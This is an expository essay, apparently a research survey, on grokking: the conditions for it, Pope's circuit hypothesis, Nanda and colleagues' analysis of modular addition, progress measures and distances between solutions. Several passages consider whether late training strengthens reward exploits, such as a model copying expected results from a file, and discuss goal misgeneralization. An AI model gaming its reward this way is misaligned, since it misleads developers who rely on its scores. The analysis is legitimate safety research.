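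Finally, training has to last long enough. If weight decay were a hundred times weaker than in the OpenAI group's usual setting, an idle weight would take 100,000 steps instead of 1,000 to shrink to 37 per cent of its original size. After 50,000 steps, it would still be at about 61 per cent.

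## The view that grokking says little about exploits or large models

Grokking needs more than long training, and many researchers think its other conditions are so unusual that the arithmetic networks are a poor guide to advanced AI. They accept that these networks change their method late in training, but they doubt that a large language model would do the same, and they see no reason to expect such a change to make a model worse. This view is compatible with any opinion about how far gradient descent travels, because it concerns only what grokking is evidence for. If this view is right, the worry about late exploits needs other support.

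### Why large models may not meet the conditions

In their 2022 analysis, Nanda and Lieberum asked whether grokking was relevant to large models and answered, "Probably not". Models such as GPT-3 train on so much text that they rarely encounter the same passage twice, and engineers try to avoid repetition because it can severely damage performance. The network that Nanda and Lieberum analyzed trained on the same 3,800 or so sums 40,000 times. Lawrence Chan objected similarly to the planner argument in *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, calling the setups that produce grokking "materially different" from language-model training.

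Test performance can hardly lag behind training performance when a network sees each example only once. The network cannot answer a new example from memory, so each training batch is also a test on unseen data, and the two scores rise together.

The dataset also has to fall within a band of sizes, as in the OpenAI experiments. To explain this, Nanda and Lieberum reasoned that memorizing costs more weight with every extra example, while a rule costs the same however many examples it covers. If each memorized example costs $c$ and the rule costs $R$, weight decay favours the rule once the number of examples $N$ is large enough that

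$$cN > R$$

For the addition of five-digit numbers, researchers searched by hand for the crossover point and saw grokking at 700 examples, out of billions of possible sums. Suppose the rule takes as much of the network's capacity as memorizing 600 sums. Memorizing 700 examples would then take only a sixth more capacity than the rule, so the pressure to switch is weak and the network memorizes first. Memorizing seven million examples would take more than ten thousand times as much capacity as the rule, so the network would learn the rule from the start. Large models would be far past the crossover point.

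Later work fits this picture. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), the range of model sizes that consistently grokked narrowed as the arithmetic task grew. For arithmetic modulo 193, 197 or 199, no model size tested showed a delay in all ten runs. More data can also remove the delay. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that chain two facts together, such as "When was Barack's wife born?" For 2,000 of the facts, the training data contained no chained questions. The network had learned its training data by about step 100,000 but needed roughly a million steps before it could reliably chain the 2,000 facts. When the researchers added chained questions about those facts, it could do so in 300,000 steps, and it used the same internal route, first working out who the wife was.

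Long training does not guarantee grokking either. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports a one-off test in which a transformer, after 1.5 million steps on arithmetic, reached about 98 per cent accuracy on the kinds of problem it was trained on and stayed at zero on the kind held out of training.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, call grokking an edge case, a surprising effect that rarely causes problems for people training models for practical use. They point out that researchers had produced it outside small algorithmic tasks mainly by starting the network with much larger weights than usual, and that attempts to see it in realistic settings had failed. Researchers have since looked for similar delays in language models, both during pretraining (*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, 2025; *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking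 in Language Models*, 2026) and during reinforcement learning (*RL Grokking Recipe*, 2025).

By 2023 Quintin Pope had come to think of grokking as a symptom of a moderately bad training setup. The setup is poor enough that the network memorizes at first, but weak regularization eventually corrects this. Better settings produce generalization at once, and Pope expected the developers of a very advanced AI to choose them.

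That is a fair reason to expect no long delays in test accuracy, because a delay is expensive and visible, and engineers will tune it away. It is less reassuring about exploits. When a model begins to game its reward, its score rises on the measure its developers are watching, so nothing prompts them to change the settings.

### Where the conditions are changing

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that grokking matters for language models because fresh text is running out, and developers who cannot find more may train for longer on what they have. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), early large models were mostly trained with a single pass over their data, and for some time the accepted practical limit was about four passes, but the developers of Phi-4 reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic text.

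Twelve passes are still far fewer than 40,000, and results from in between give little reason to expect late generalization. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a standard language model did best on held-out text at around the 16th pass, then got steadily worse as it moved towards memorization, the reverse of grokking.

Reinforcement learning is a clearer exception, because developers can have a model attempt the same problem again and again. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a single maths problem, which it attempted 1,024 times per step. Its score on a set of 500 other problems rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, although some of the gain from this kind of training comes from learning to present answers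 in the expected format. With one such problem, about wind pressure on a sail, training accuracy levelled off before step 100, but the model's average score on six tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540.

Wang and colleagues distinguish this from grokking because weight decay made almost no difference. On the 500 problems, the model scored 71.8 per cent without it and 71.4 per cent with it. So a language model can keep changing after it has apparently mastered its training task, even without weight decay, grokking's usual regularizer. The effect did not appear when they trained on 1,209 problems, because test scores had begun to fall before training accuracy levelled off. Developers normally train on many problems, so the single-problem runs show little more than that the effect is possible.

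Carvalho and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Grokking Explained*, question whether grokking requires a small dataset and careful tuning. They built artificial datasets in which some subcategories were rare in training, and obtained grokking with plentiful data and little tuning. In their account, a small dataset matters only because it makes the training data differ from the test data. If they are right, deployed models face the essential condition for grokking all the time, since users ask for things that training did not cover.

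Nanda and Lieberum's "Probably not" is also limited to the delay between memorizing and generalizing. They still saw sudden improvements in small networks when they supplied enough fresh data to remove the delay, and they thought such abrupt learning was probably common in large models.

### Circuits that serve many examples

The other argument is that, in the best-known cases of grokking, late training moves the network toward a more general solution. In 2022 Pope proposed an explanation. Each training example pushes the network to strengthen whatever circuits helped to get that example right, so a circuit that helps with many examples is strengthened more often than one that helps with a single example. Shallow circuits form first because they are easier to build, but general ones are better maintained and eventually overtake them.

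His toy example has only two facts to memorize. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that look for particular items in the input and pass on information about them. The network could use a separate head for each fact, which looks for that fact's input and produces its answer, or one shared head that looks for either input and produces the matching answer. Both arrangements memorize the two facts, and both would fail on a third. But in one pass through the data, training reinforces each separate head once and the shared head twice. While the network trains on the second fact, nothing maintains the head that serves only the first, and the updates may damage it.

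Suppose a model trains on 1,000 examples, one at a time, with weight decay of 0.1 per cent per step. A circuit that serves only one example would fade to about 37 per cent of its strength before that example recurs, while a circuit that serves 100 evenly spaced examples would lose about 1 per cent between reinforcements.

"General" here means only that a circuit gets many training examples right. Success on new cases comes later, when the network can cover more training examples only by computing the rule behind them. Pope thought there were useful stages before that. For example, on a clock, ordinary addition gives the right answer whenever the total is below 12, so a circuit for ordinary addition could replace a good part of a memorized table before the network learned anything about wrapping around.

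Pope had not tested the hypothesis when he published it, and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, disagreed in the discussion that followed. Shah guessed that the network memorizes, then drifts more or less at random until it reaches the rule, and quickly becomes confident in it. He suggested testing this by raising the learning rate sharply once test accuracy starts to climb, which should speed up the rest if the drift is over by then. Pope and another commenter tried several versions with inconsistent results. In one of Pope's runs, a tenfold increase prevented the network from ever generalizing well, while a fiftyfold increase made it generalize sooner. Shah accepted this as a point against his account.

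Shah's more important claim for large models was that Pope's story was probably right for most networks and wrong for grokking. In language, shallow circuits can merge into slightly broader ones, which gives smooth progress. Arithmetic may offer only two useful solutions, the memorized table and the true rule. A sudden late switch from one to the other would then be peculiar to tasks without intermediate solutions.

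Under Pope's hypothesis, late change looks benign because many exploits are narrow tricks. Printing the expected result of one test helps only with that test, while skill at writing correct programs helps with all of them. If circuits that help with more examples eventually replace narrower ones, further training should remove exploits learned early.

### General solutions to the wrong problem

Some exploits are broadly useful. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 programming tasks and can reach a file of expected results in each one. Knowledge of graph algorithms might help with 50 of the tasks, while a habit of finding the file and copying from it would help with all 1,000. On Pope's count, the exploit would receive twenty times as much reinforcement, and it would also be the more general solution in his sense. Under the hypothesis, training favours whatever works most often, which is reassuring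 only where the intended behaviour works more often than the alternatives.

In a small illustration from the experiment on a single maths problem, Wang and colleagues changed the rewarded answer to 4, which is wrong. The model learned to give it, and its best score on the 500 other problems was 57.0 per cent. A run with no reward for answers, only an incentive to vary its output, reached 63.4 per cent. Training on the wrong answer had strengthened the rewarded behaviour and made the model somewhat worse at mathematics.

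A system can learn an unintended goal even when the reward is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses that term for cases where a system competently pursues such a goal, with good results in training and bad results in new situations. The standard example is the game-playing agent that ran to the right, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the agent received reward only when it collected the coin, so its designers had specified the goal correctly. But pursuing either "collect the coin" or "go to the end of the level" succeeded on every training level, so each goal would have received the same reinforcement. Pope's hypothesis therefore gives no reason to expect the first to displace the second, however long training lasts.

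Better generalization can even make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model that predicts the outcomes of its actions and another that predicts their reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the outcome model makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong thing. Pope had a related worry that an AI might come to prefer broad abstractions that match human ones up to human ability but diverge beyond it, so that alignment that looked natural at first could later collapse.

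### What counts as more general

In the arithmetic experiments, researchers tested generalization on held-out entries from the same table as the training data. This is a good test of whether a network has learned the rule for the table, but it cannot distinguish two solutions that agree on the whole table and differ elsewhere. An exploit may differ from the intended behaviour in exactly this way.

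He and colleagues found that a similar problem arises even with skills. They gave their networks 2,000 new facts and asked chained questions about them. A grokked network could often answer at once when the new fact came first in the chain, but when it came second, the network identified the linking person and then failed to finish the answer. In another run, the researchers added chained questions that used the 2,000 under-practised facts only in second place. The test curve looked like ordinary grokking, but the network did not find its answers by identifying the linking person, and it later failed to combine new facts with old ones. They call this "fake grokking". In these runs, a late jump in test accuracy did not prove that the intended mechanism had formed. The details may not carry over to most language models, which, unlike these networks, do not reuse the same weights at every layer.

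Late change can also move a network away from the general solution. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) repeated two classic grokking experiments and continued training for longer. A network trained to read handwritten digits reached its best test accuracy at about a million steps. By ten million, its test accuracy had fallen to about 50 per cent, while its training accuracy remained perfect. A transformer that had grokked modular addition also collapsed. Prakash and Martin traced part of the damage in the digit network to weights that had overfit to individual training images. Adding weight decay reduced that network's collapse, which suggests that the direction of late change depends on the pressures that remain once the training answers are right.

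## Whether the path was gradual all along

If grokking is a gradual descent, checkpoints from before the jump in test accuracy should contain a partly formed version of the rule the network eventually learns. Finding it requires knowing what that rule looks like inside a network. Nanda and colleagues learned this by reverse-engineering a trained network, and their 2023 study is still the best evidence that the change was under way all along.

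Researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112, with totals that wrap round at 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums for training and the rest for testing. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch, or pass through the data. They trained for 40,000 epochs with a weight decay of 1. The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the test sums stayed low for thousands of epochs and reached nearly 100 per cent only after about epoch 10,000.

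### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo 113 can be done on a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, numbered 0 to 112. Adding 100 and 50 means turning the hand 100 marks from zero and then another 50. The hand passes zero once, which subtracts 113 from 150, and stops at the correct answer, 37.

The trained network added in much this way. It converted each number $a$ into an angle $wa$, where

$$w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

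and the whole number $k$ is the frequency, or how many marks the hand moves for each unit. The network stored the angle as the pair $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, which give the position of the hand's tip. Two identities from school trigonometry then add angles using only multiplication, addition and subtraction:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

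The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 100 lands on mark 44, because 14 × 100 = 1,400, which is 12 full turns and 44 marks. The number 50 lands on mark 22. As angles, these are 140.2 and 70.1 degrees, so the first identity gives

$$(-0.768)(0.341) - (0.640)(0.940) \approx -0.864$$

and the second gives −0.504. Those are the cosine and sine of 210.3 degrees, which is mark 66. The number 37 also lands on mark 66.

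To pick an answer, the network gave every candidate $c$ a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

At frequency 14, the score reaches its maximum of 1 only at $c = 37$. But 45 scores 0.998, because eight units move the hand 112 marks, almost a full turn. Other frequencies separate the two more clearly. At frequency 35, 45 scores −0.990. If all five waves were weighted equally, the scores would sum to 5 for 37 and about 1.4 for 45.

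Patterns in a network's weights may play no part in its answers, so Nanda and colleagues tested the account by removing parts of the network's computation. When they rewrote its outputs as a sum of waves and kept only those at the five key frequencies, the test loss fell by 70 per cent, so the other waves had slightly worsened the predictions. When they removed the ten directions that carried the key waves into the output (a sine and a cosine for each frequency), the loss rose to 5.27, compared with 4.73 for a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, learned the same method with three or four frequencies each.

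### The rule before the jump

Once the researchers understood the finished method, they could check how much of it was already present in the earlier checkpoints. They built two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly during training and move before a visible jump in performance.

Restricted loss is the loss computed after keeping only the key waves in a checkpoint's outputs (plus a constant). A low value means that the rule already works when nothing interferes with it. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after deleting the key waves. Memorizing a table gives no reason to expect it to concentrate in a few waves, so deleting five waves should hardly hurt a network that has memorized its answers but should badly hurt one that computes them.

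The measures divided the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the important middle phase, the training and test curves barely changed for 8,000 epochs. But excluded loss rose, which means the network relied more and more on the key waves to answer sums it had already memorized. The total size of the weights also fell. The network gradually replaced memorization with calculation while still getting the training answers right. This counts against the idea that it wanders at random until it happens on the rule.

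Test accuracy stayed low through this phase because the memorized part of the network also affects the answers to new sums, in effect adding an arbitrary amount to each of the 113 scores. Suppose the rule gives the right answer a lead of one unit over each of its 112 rivals, while leftover memory adds a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of one unit to every score. The right answer then scores highest only about 8 per cent of the time. If the lead doubles and the standard deviation halves, this rises to about 91 per cent, so a moderate change in each part produces a large change in accuracy.

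When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key waves in their checkpoints, accuracy rose earlier in training than it did for the whole network, so the rule was usable before the noise was gone. Once the rule could answer the training sums with smaller weights than the memorized table needed, weight decay removed the table, and test accuracy jumped.

The rule improved gradually but unevenly, since restricted loss did not fall at a steady rate and its curve bent at about the point where grokking began. All five runs finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times in each, and the researchers could not predict when. Still, in a run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose and the network never grokked, which suggests that excluded loss was tracking something that generalization needs.

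### Hidden progress in a search problem

The idea of a progress measure came from an earlier experiment on a task where partial success doesn't show up in accuracy. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on strings of digits, each either +1 or −1, where the right answer is the product of a few of them. The task is closely related to the one Pearce and colleagues later used. In a typical case, three digits out of 50 matter, and the network has to find the right trio among 19,600 possibilities. A guess with two right digits and one wrong one predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, so a learner can't tell from its accuracy that it is getting closer.

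Most of the networks showed no apparent progress for a long stretch, and then their error fell rapidly. Two results suggest that the networks were not searching blindly during that stretch, or "stumbling in the dark", as the researchers called it. Blind search would sometimes succeed early by luck, but in a million trials of one set-up no run succeeded near the start. Repeated runs from the same initial weights also finished at similar times even when they saw different examples, whereas chance in a blind search would have spread those times out.

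The first gradient already distinguishes the inputs that matter from those that don't, as a small case shows. The inputs are strings of five digits, each 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. A single unit adds up the digits and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1, and the loss falls when the output agrees in sign with the right answer. Averaged over all 32 strings, the first step raises each of the two relevant weights by 3/16 and lowers each of the three irrelevant weights by 1/16, both times the learning rate. One unit can't compute the product of two digits, so its error doesn't reveal this progress.

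For larger problems the separation is much fainter, and training has to amplify it. Barak and colleagues proved that in an idealized network this produces a plateau followed by a sudden improvement, even though nothing in the process is sudden. Their network splits the digits into groups, each with one relevant digit, takes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums together. With three groups and all weights starting at 1, each relevant weight $v$ grows at the rate

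$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

while the irrelevant weights stay where they are. The relevant weight doubles by $t = 0.5$ and reaches 10 by $t = 0.9$. But if each group has 10,000 digits, the irrelevant ones together contribute random noise of about 100. The error therefore stays above 49 per cent until about $t = 0.97$, and then falls to nothing by $t = 1$. Someone who watched only the error would think that the network had learned everything in the last 3 per cent of the run.

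In the researchers' practical experiments, the largest distance any single weight had moved from its starting value grew steadily while the error was flat.

Most of these networks saw fresh examples at every step and so had nothing to memorize. A plateau followed by a jump can therefore occur without the network first memorizing a solution and then discarding it. When Barak and colleagues used a small, fixed training set with weight decay, they also saw grokking.

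### Pass-or-fail scores

Some sudden jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a model must write a ten-symbol answer and gets each symbol right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the model passes with probability $p^{10}$. The pass rate is 0.1 per cent when $p$ is 0.5, 11 per cent when $p$ is 0.8, and 90 per cent when $p$ is 0.99. On a graph, the pass rate appears to jump even though the underlying skill improved smoothly.

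Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that "emergent abilities", which seem to appear abruptly as language models get larger, may mostly develop gradually. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found mostly smooth curves when they replotted the results with continuous scores, though they allowed that some real jumps could exist.

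Accuracy in the arithmetic experiments is also pass-or-fail, because only the candidate with the highest score counts. But this can't fully explain grokking, because test loss is continuous and it too stayed high for thousands of epochs before dropping suddenly. To reveal the gradual change, Nanda and colleagues had to split the network's output into the part that followed the rule and the part that did not.

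Studies of language models give similar evidence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two sets of multiple-choice questions by accuracy, by the probability assigned to the correct choice, and by squared error. On all three measures, performance began to improve once the model's training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scored models on addition with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any symbol in each answer. The scores of different runs still fell into two separate clusters.

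A network can also improve abruptly when each of its parts changes gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which many attention heads gradually learned to continue repeated sequences, and their contributions added up to an abrupt improvement. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them, and that researchers still can't reliably tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends that when a score with a threshold jumps, researchers check whether the internal mechanism changed.

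### Other tasks and other measures

Restricted and excluded loss apply only to networks that add using sines and cosines. If gradual progress is a general feature of late transitions, measures that don't depend on a particular algorithm should show it too.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, proposed a simpler quantity for arithmetic with wrapping totals. They took the list of numbers that the network uses to represent each symbol and averaged the distance between the lists for neighbouring symbols, such as 5 and 6:

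$$\text{MED} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1} \lVert \phi(i+1) - \phi(i) \rVert$$

Here $p$ is the number at which totals wrap round, $\phi(i)$ is the network's representation of $i$, and $\phi(p)$ means $\phi(0)$. This measure is much easier to compute than a set of waves, and they report that it changes almost exactly as the test loss does. It is therefore a convenient stand-in for the test loss but poor evidence of hidden progress, which would have to show up while the test loss was still flat. It also works only where it makes sense to call two symbols neighbours.

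*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) took a more general approach. It distinguishes a network's last layer, which reads off the answer, from the earlier layers, which produce an internal representation of the question. It then measures how cleanly the representation separates questions with different answers. The representations are projected onto a small number of randomly chosen dimensions, and the critical dimension is the smallest number at which flat boundaries still separate the groups at least half the time. A lower critical dimension means cleaner separation. Computing it requires the right answers, but no theory of how the network finds them.

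Chou and colleagues tracked the critical dimension in transformers and simpler networks trained on modular addition, on combining rearrangements of five objects, and on products of hidden digits. It fell throughout training, with 20 to 80 per cent of the total fall on training examples coming before test accuracy started to rise. On test examples, the share was 5 to 50 per cent. They take this as evidence against a strict version of the theory that a network starts with lazy training, with its features fixed, and switches abruptly to rich training. They have a good case, since under the strict version there should be no fall before the rise. But the low end of the range only weakly supports a gradual path, because where 5 per cent of the fall on test examples came early, nearly all of it came during or after the rise in test accuracy.

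The same tools gave a different result for a network that reads handwritten digits, a well-known case of grokking outside arithmetic. To produce the delay, experimenters start with weights more than four times their usual size and train on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Chou and colleagues found that the network's representation got worse during the delay. The network eventually reached about 80 per cent accuracy on new images, while an older and much simpler method gets close to 98 per cent. With ordinary weights and all the data, the delay disappeared. They concluded that this case was an artefact of bad training conditions, so a long delay before a jump in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a network is building a rule.

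The result hardest to reconcile with the gradual account comes from a task that is, if anything, simpler than modular addition. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to say whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. The right answers form a checkerboard on the 48-by-48 grid of all pairs, so Lin and Wang could build an equivalent of restricted loss by keeping only the checkerboard part of a network's output. They computed this loss for four runs.

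It stayed near chance for almost the entire wait of thousands of epochs and started to improve only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. The measures that had worked for Barak and colleagues did no better. The weights moved early in training and then stayed at a roughly constant distance from their starting point, and the internal feature that matched the rule stayed close to zero until the jump.

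Lin and Wang found that the network's response to changes in weight decay shifted before it generalized. They raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalized. In one run, these pulses had no consistent effect before about epoch 5,000. After that, larger increases reliably brought generalization forward and larger decreases delayed it, although test accuracy was still at chance. This pattern was in place roughly 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs.

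Lin and Wang found that the network was changing during the wait, but they did not find a partly built rule. It looks more as if the network had settled into a course, with weight decay controlling its speed, and the rule appeared near the end. The runs were also unusual. Of the 1,000 networks they trained on this task, 105 had a long enough wait, a sharp enough jump and a good enough final score, and they analysed the first 30 of those.

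### What a gradual path shows

Grokking, at least on modular addition, can be explained without supposing that gradient descent jumped from one solution to another. The steps were so small that the weights could hardly have jumped anyway. Nanda and colleagues showed that the network's computation also changed gradually, while its answers to the training examples stayed correct. Defenders of local search had predicted this, and the result supports their view, because a network that kept relying on memorized answers until epoch 9,400 would have been hard to explain by gradual descent.

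But people who worry about late change can cite the same run just as well, because a gradual path can still end far from where it started. The network hardly used the five key frequencies at epoch 1,400, but by the end of training it did worse than chance without them.

The result also bears on the proposal to penalize half-formed bad skills before they become dangerous, which depends on those skills being detectable in behaviour. In the arithmetic network, the half-formed rule was present for thousands of epochs without noticeably changing the answers on unseen sums, because leftover memorization outweighed it. A tester with access only to the answers would have had nothing to penalize. Excluded loss would have revealed the coming change, but computing it would have required already knowing about the waves.

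In a larger model, an early solution might not hide a later one so completely. Most habits a language model picks up are unlike a memorized table, which gives useless answers to new questions. With less interference, a half-formed skill might be easier to see.

### The problem of hindsight

Nanda and colleagues chose the key frequencies by looking at the finished network, then measured how close earlier checkpoints had come to using them. This is a reason for some suspicion, because a path always approaches the place where it ends. If a person takes 10,000 steps in random directions, their squared distance from the spot where they finish shrinks, on average, by the same amount with each step. A graph of that distance would look like steady progress towards a goal, even though the steps were random.

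I don't think this objection defeats the finding. Restricted loss measures whether a checkpoint's key waves give the right answers, which is a harder test than resemblance to the final weights. The researchers also describe a version of excluded loss that doesn't use the final network's choice of frequencies, but deletes each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and takes the largest loss. The two versions gave broadly similar curves.

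Even this version assumes that waves are the right thing to look for, and people knew that only because Nanda and colleagues had already worked out how the network does the task. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises a related objection, that showing a network can do modular addition with waves doesn't explain why training would find them. It notes that earlier analyses assumed the waves from the start. For instance, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a detailed account of how the strength of each wave grows through training, but it begins by rewriting the weights in terms of waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data instead.

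This objection applies less to the measure that Barak and colleagues used, because they derived it from a theory of the first gradient steps and did not need to know which digits the network would end up using. But the measure was uninformative on the checkerboard task, where the weights stopped moving away from their starting point early on. Adapting such a measure to a new problem may therefore take a good deal of hindsight.

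The formal definition of a progress measure does not help much either. Gu and colleagues define one as a function of the weights and the step number from which a yes-or-no rule can tell whether the phenomenon has occurred. Read literally, this definition admits test accuracy itself. For a single run it even admits the step number, since a rule that returns "yes" after epoch 10,000 would be correct if the phenomenon occurred then. The definition omits the useful part of the idea, that the measure should move early and for a reason connected to the later jump.

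The responses to changes in weight decay have a similar problem. Lin and Wang had to continue each altered run until it generalized to detect the orderly pattern, which took 3,310 separate runs for their main example. Nobody could have computed the pattern at epoch 5,000 from the checkpoints available then.

Barez and colleagues find in their survey that nearly all the evidence of internal changes preceding changes in behaviour comes from working backwards, with researchers analysing a finished mechanism and then looking for traces of it in saved checkpoints. This limits what the traces show about whether the change was gradual, because researchers looking for a smooth quantity behind a known jump have many to choose from and are more likely to publish one that worked.

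In a fairer test, researchers would write down exactly how they would compute the measure before anyone had seen the finished network. They would train networks on a task whose solution nobody had worked out, and record the measure at every checkpoint before looking at later ones. Then they would analyse the finished network to see whether its method had changed.

Showing that a measure tracks the gradual growth of a rule also requires runs in which no transition ever came. As Xu (2026) points out in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy might be about to grok or might never generalize. Such runs are easy to find. Of the 1,000 networks that Lin and Wang trained on the checkerboard task, only 177 finished with at least 95 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs. If a measure rose just as steadily in the other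 823, it would be tracking training time rather than the growth of a rule.

The critical dimension comes closest to meeting these conditions, since it can be computed on any task with labelled answers. But Chou and colleagues deliberately chose three arithmetic-like tasks whose solutions other researchers had already worked out. That was sensible for checking a new tool, but it leaves out the harder test of tasks whose solutions are unknown.

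A success in that test would be easier to interpret than a failure. If a measure chosen in advance began to change thousands of steps before an unexplained jump, and stayed flat in networks that never jumped, the case for a gradual path would no longer rest on hindsight. If the measure stayed flat until the jump, the network might have changed quickly, or the measure might not have tracked the part that was changing. The checkerboard experiment leaves this doubt, because the rule may have been forming in the network before it affected the output.

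## What it means for one solution to be far from another

A network can change its method gradually and still end up far from where it started. How far depends on whether researchers compare checkpoints by their weights, their answers, or the calculations that produce those answers. Two checkpoints that are close by one of these measures can be far apart by another.

### Distance between weights

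The simplest measure is the straight-line distance between the starting weights and the final ones, $\lVert w_T - w_0 \rVert$. It is at least the difference between their norms, which are their distances from zero. For example, if the starting weights are 5 units from zero and the final weights are 3 units from zero, they are at least 2 units apart.

Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, trained ten small networks to add numbers modulo 127. The weight norm averaged 255.5 at the start, 185.1 when the networks had just fitted their training data (after about 1,100 steps), and 71.9 when they generalized (after about 8,200). The generalizing weights were therefore at least 183.6 units from the start, or 72 per cent of the starting norm, and at least 113.2 units from the memorizing weights. In lazy training, the distance from the start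 is a tiny fraction of the starting norm.

But most of the starting norm has little to do with any solution. The networks represent their inputs with two tables of 127 × 256 random numbers, which together have a norm of about 255. Weight decay shrinks random numbers that serve no purpose, so the distance includes losing this noise as well as building a rule. Shrinkage is also an unreliable sign of progress. On the checkerboard task, Lin and Wang found that the weight norm stayed within about 4 per cent of its value when the network first fit the training data, throughout the delay before it generalized.

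A second measure is the length of the path, found by adding up the lengths of all the steps. Because steps can cancel, it can far exceed the distance between the two ends. Ten thousand steps of 0.001 in random directions make a path of length 10 but leave the network only about 0.1 units from where it began. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, describe the relation between the net movement $R$ and the path length $s$ with an exponent:

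$$R^2 \propto s^{\alpha}, \qquad D = \frac{2}{\alpha}$$

A straight path has $D = 1$ and a random walk has $D = 2$.

In one-layer transformers trained to compute $x^2 + y$ modulo 67, the average distance a layer's weights moved in 20 epochs fell from about 1 unit to about 0.01 during the first hundred epochs, and it kept falling to about 0.0001 by epoch 10,000. Even at 0.01 units per 20 epochs, the weights can travel as far in 2,000 epochs as they did in the first 20.

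After memorization, $D$ fell to about 1, so the path was nearly straight within each window. This doesn't show that the whole path was nearly straight, because a winding path can also look straight over a short stretch. The path was also more likely to be smooth because the only randomness in training was a very small amount of added noise.

### Different weights, same function

The weights can move a long way without changing anything the network does. Take a network with one unit and two weights:

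$$f(x) = w_2 \, \mathrm{relu}(w_1 x)$$

Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight, applies relu, and multiplies the result by a second weight. Relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With the weights (1, 4), an input of 3 becomes 3 and then 12. With the weights (2, 2), it becomes 6 and then 12. The two networks give the same output for every input, although their weights are $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} = \sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, apart. The weights (0.01, 400) also give the same function, and they are about 396 units from (1, 4). *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) uses the identity $\mathrm{relu}(x) = \mathrm{relu}(\alpha x)/\alpha$, which holds for any positive $\alpha$, to illustrate that many settings of the weights can produce one function.

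Weight decay does distinguish between (1, 4) and (2, 2). The norm of (1, 4) is 4.12, while the norm of (2, 2) is 2.83, the smallest possible for two weights whose product is 4. Training with weak weight decay would therefore move the weights from (1, 4) towards (2, 2), with almost no effect on the answers.

Reordering units creates even more copies. If two units in the same layer swap places and take their connections with them, the network still computes the same function. The networks that Luo and colleagues trained had 512 units in their hidden layer, so each solution has more than $10^{1166}$ equivalent arrangements. Two networks can therefore be far apart only because their units are in a different order.

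### Same training answers, different function

Networks can also agree on all their training data and behave differently everywhere else. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives an example with only three weights:

$$\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3$$

The only training example is the input (1, 1, 1) with the answer 3, so any weights that add up to 3 fit it perfectly. The weights (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are about 2.45 units apart, only slightly farther apart than the two equivalent networks above. But given the input (0, 5, 7), the network with weights (3, 0, 0) outputs 0 and the one with weights (1, 1, 1) outputs 12.

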